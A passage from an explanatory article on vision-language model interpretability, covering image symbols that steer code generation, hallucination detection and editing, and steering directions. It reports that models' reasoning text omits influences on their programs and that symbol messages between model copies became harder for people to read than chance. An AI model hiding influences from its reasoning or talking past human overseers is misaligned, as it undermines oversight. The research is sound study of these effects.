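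In another version of the experiment, where the prompt did not mention the image, some symbols still raised the share of recursive solutions by up to 100 percentage points in Claude, 60 in Gemini and 50 in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's reasoning never mentioned the image, and Gemini's didn't about half the time.

A model computes its reasoning text from the same vectors as its program, but nothing in that computation guarantees that the text lists every influence on the program. For example, if a heart symbol directly raises the probability of the words that begin a recursive function, the model can write the program without mentioning the heart in its reasoning. Someone who read only the text would then miss the heart's influence or attribute it to the wrong symbol.

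### Pictures that models use to communicate

Tartaglini and colleagues also had models try to influence each other. A sender chose a symbol or wrote code to draw a picture, saw how the receiver's programs changed, and could revise its choice up to 20 times. The sender and receiver were copies of the same model. Even so, when Claude had to encourage recursion, it usually followed human conventions and began with spirals, infinity signs and arrows rather than the hearts and triangles that affected it most.

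In a second game, the receiver had to pick the right concept or short story from four options. The receiver chose correctly on the first attempt in 91.2% of games with free drawings, but in only 47.8% of games with up to five symbols from the fixed set. In 30.7% of the symbol games, the receiver still hadn't chosen correctly after five attempts.

Seven people then tried to interpret the pictures. For the symbols with the strongest effects on programming, their guesses matched the real effect only about 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. When a sender using symbols failed at first but later succeeded, people understood the failed attempt better than the successful one:

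| Message | First attempt, which failed | Final attempt, which succeeded | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion or iteration | 66.7% | 44.4% | 50% |
| Concept | 56.7% | 40.0% | 25% |
| Story | 77.8% | 55.6% | 25% |

Feedback from the receiver seems to have pushed the symbols away from meanings people recognise, while free drawings stayed easy for people to understand. The study was small, and the comparison leaves out games that succeeded at once, whose symbols may have been clear to everyone.

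Hearts and spirals are harmless, but images can also carry unwanted instructions to a model.

### Detecting objects that aren't there

A vision-language model hallucinates an object when it describes one that isn't in the image. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to look for such objects in LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. They applied the lens to every image patch i at every layer ℓ of the language model, and kept the highest probability of the object's name o:

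c_o = max over ℓ and i of softmax( W_U h_ℓ,i )[o]

An object's internal confidence is the highest probability that any image patch gives its name at any layer. If a caption mentions a fork but the internal confidence for "fork" is low, the fork is probably invented. Detecting invented objects with internal confidence, rather than with the probability the model gave the word when writing the caption, improved average precision by 22% for LLaVA and 47% for InstructBLIP.

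The researchers then tried to remove the invented objects. They processed the object's name as text, took its vector t from a chosen layer, and edited every image vector h that pointed partly towards it:

h′ = h − α (h · t / ‖t‖²) t, if h · t > 0

If h is (3, 1) and t is (1, 0), then α = 1 gives (0, 1), which has nothing left in the direction of t. For LLaVA, the researchers used α = 3.5, which would give (−7.5, 1) in this example. An edit that large pushes the vectors away from the object as well as erasing it.

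When applied to one object at a time, the edit removed 86.0% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 6.9% of real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%. This suggests that the image vectors represent invented objects only weakly. When the researchers used low internal confidence to choose which objects to remove, the number of hallucinated objects in 500 captions fell from 583 to 444 for LLaVA (23.8%) and from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP (25.7%). The best alternative, an earlier method that adjusts how the model chooses words, reduced the numbers to 462 and 472, so the edit's advantage over it was much smaller.

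### Retests and improvements in 2026

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, retested internal confidence and four other internal methods on six models. They also tested a method that uses only an object's position in the caption, on the assumption that later objects are more likely to be hallucinated. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that the method rates a random hallucinated object as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 50%.

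| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the model's output | 73.4% | 68.5% | 71.9% |
| Internal confidence | 78.6% | 69.1% | 76.2% |
| Relative position in the caption | 84.7% | 74.2% | 80.5% |
| Attention to the image | 81.1% | 79.3% | 81.3% |

Internal confidence did better than output uncertainty, though only slightly for Qwen3-VL. Position alone usually did better than both, perhaps because models tend to describe large, obvious objects first. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to begin with the least obvious objects, position became a poor guide, and two methods based on attention fell to near chance.

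Another test replaced each photograph with a blank grey image but kept the original caption. A detector that relies on the image should then fail, and internal confidence did, whereas the scores of the two attention methods hardly changed. Although internal confidence has a lower average score than the attention methods, this result suggests it is better evidence about what the model found in the image.

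The grey image also helped to separate types of error. If the model would still choose the same wrong word without the photograph, the error probably comes from language habits, such as expecting a fork beside a plate. Internal methods were clearly better than output probabilities at finding these errors, but had no clear advantage for errors that depended on the image. The signals were partly complementary, since combining position, internal methods and output probabilities gave a precision-recall score of 0.71, compared with 0.51 for position alone.

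*VisER* (2026) combines visual evidence for an object with a measure of how much the model relies on the image rather than the preceding text. It reached an average AUROC of 84.9% on COCO, 3.6 points above the best earlier method it tested. It also found that an invented object can have strong internal support if it fits the scene, so a confident reading doesn't prove that the object is there.

Lee, Lee and Park (2026) found in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* that editing a model's vectors using the difference between true and false captions often barely changed the gap between the scores of the right and wrong words, so the model still wrote the wrong word. These edits also reduced the model's attention to the image. The researchers therefore added directions from pairs of photographs that differ only in whether an object is present, and report fewer hallucinations without a loss of visual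 ability.

### Seeing, reasoning or wording?

Suppose a model says that a pig has four legs in a picture edited to show five. It may have failed to see the extra leg, seen it but reasoned badly, or represented the right count and still written the usual one. Reading the model's vectors can help distinguish these cases. If no classifier can recover the number five from the visual tokens, the model probably failed to see the extra leg. If five is readable in the middle layers but the last layers favour four, as in many of the counting errors discussed earlier, the information was lost later. The DARE experiments found a similar pattern for hallucinated objects, since the correct word was often among the model's five most probable words.

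Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found that the more the vectors for two concepts overlapped, the more often models made certain other errors in pictures with several objects. Changing the vectors could also make a model report a red flower as blue. Researchers might therefore be able to use the overlap between vectors to predict which concepts a model is likely to confuse.

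However, a diagnosis doesn't always require access to the vectors. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around every instance of an object, such as each of the pig's legs. They also asked the original question with a written description in place of the image. A model that draws the boxes correctly but answers wrongly from the image has probably detected the evidence. If it also answers correctly from the description, its reasoning is probably sound, and the likely fault is that it didn't use what it detected.

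To measure this, they compared edited pictures with their originals:

USE = P( the answers differ, given that the boxes differ )

For Qwen3-VL-8B, USE was only 10.9% on pictures that contradict a familiar count. Putting the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question raised USE to 60.9%. In a version with higher image resolution, adding the boxes raised accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8%. InternVL3.5-8B also followed its boxes more often when they were added, but its accuracy did not improve because the boxes were usually wrong.

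The method also shows which remedy to try. Higher resolution raised Qwen's accuracy on small objects in large photographs from 59.2% to 82.7%, while written reasoning didn't help. On geometry problems, written reasoning raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 72.5%, and higher resolution helped little.

### Do directions found in text work on images?

Researchers have found many concept directions in text-only models. The evidence is mixed on whether these directions also work on visual tokens, but if they do, much of that research would carry over to images.

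In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make LLaVA-NeXT describe one kind of object as another. Directions calculated from photographs worked. For example, adding a "pizza" direction to a picture of hay bales on a farm produced a description of a picnic. Directions calculated from words did no better than random ones, whether they came from the unembedding matrix or from the vectors of words inside the model. The researchers attribute this to the visual tokens resembling text mainly in later layers, when the model no longer uses them. Erasing all visual tokens after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions.

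In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) had more success with general concepts. They took directions for spatial relations and counting from the text-only models that three vision-language models were built on. The best direction raised accuracy on questions about spatial relations by up to 7.3 points, while the best of 30 written instructions changed it by between −2.0 and +2.0. Judging by the scores, the test had about 150 questions, so 7.3 points is only about 11 more correct answers. When the researchers changed only the visual tokens, the effect was smaller, with the same kind of direction changing accuracy by +2.7, −0.7 and +3.3 points in the three models. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing how the models processed the question.

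The strongest success concerns emotions. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for six emotions separately from stories and from photographs of faces. Within each model, the two directions for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15–0.31. But in all three models tested, adding the story-based directions to the visual tokens of new faces changed the reported emotion about as well as adding the photo-based ones. Random directions had almost no effect. In a separate test with Qwen3-VL, emotion directions changed the reported emotion for 47% of faces on average, but the reported gender for only 2%.

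Several differences could explain why Xing and colleagues succeeded where Rajaram and colleagues failed. Averaging over many stories may isolate a concept better than a single word does, and choosing among six emotions is easier than describing a different object. The studies also used different models. The kind of text direction matters too, since GLM-5.2 responded to directions from the Jacobian lens but not to rows of the unembedding matrix. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

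Concept dictionaries learned from text don't always fit images either. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that visual tokens began to fit such a dictionary in the later layers of Gemma models, but never did so in Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the connector to minimise the usual captioning loss plus the error of the text dictionary:

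L = L_caption + average of ‖SAE(h) − h‖²

This roughly tripled how often the dictionary's labels matched the image and let the researchers remove or replace individual objects. It makes the system easier to interpret, but doesn't show that ordinary connectors produce such vectors.

A transferred direction can also have a real effect that is too weak to change the model's answer. In further tests by Murphy and Brostow, directions from language models raised the intended class in image classifiers from an average rank of 495 to 94 out of 1,000. The intended class reached the top five for a little over 20% of images.

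### Would a simpler test do?

The most direct alternative to reading vectors is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Tartaglini and colleagues discovered the effect of the heart this way. Such tests work on models whose weights are secret, and they measure the behaviour people care about.

Tests that change a model's input can still mislead if the change is poorly chosen. Ding and colleagues showed Qwen pictures edited to contradict a familiar count, such as a pig with an extra leg. Qwen gave the familiar count for 75.9% of the edited pictures, but for only 16.6% of the questions without any picture. Seeing a pig apparently triggered the answer "four". Replacing the edited pictures with a grey image removed this trigger and changed 94.6% of the answers, which could wrongly suggest that Qwen had answered from what the pictures showed. Comparing the edited picture with the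 original revealed that the model was ignoring the extra leg.

Another simple test is to ask the model whether an object is really there. *CLOSE* (2026) measured what internal vectors add to this test on Qwen3-VL-8B, grouping objects by how confidently the model said "yes". Within these groups, the AUROC was 49–87% with the model's answer alone and 60–90% with internal vectors as well. The practical gain on COCO was modest. When both methods rejected the same number of objects, the combined method kept 324 real objects that asking alone rejected, but rejected 302 other real objects that asking alone kept.

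Internal readings are most useful for questions that behavioural tests can't easily answer. They can show where information disappears, down to the patch or layer, and researchers can use them to check a caption without a second, edited photograph. Readings can also help researchers decide what to test. For example, CLIP's multimodal neurons are a reason to test it with misleading labels, like the one on the apple, and auditors of Claude models have used natural language autoencoders to look for causes of odd behaviour. A reading can then guide an intervention, as in the edit that turned an ant into an iPod.

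No one has yet shown that internal readings offer an advantage in the case of the red heart. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the heart's visual tokens may lie near the model's representation of recursion, and propose measuring this in open models. If the tokens do lie near it, removing the "recursion" direction from them should make the model return to loops, while removing an unrelated direction of the same size should not. If the measurement also predicted the effects of untested symbols, researchers would not have to generate 5,760 programs for each model to test 288 symbols on a single exercise.
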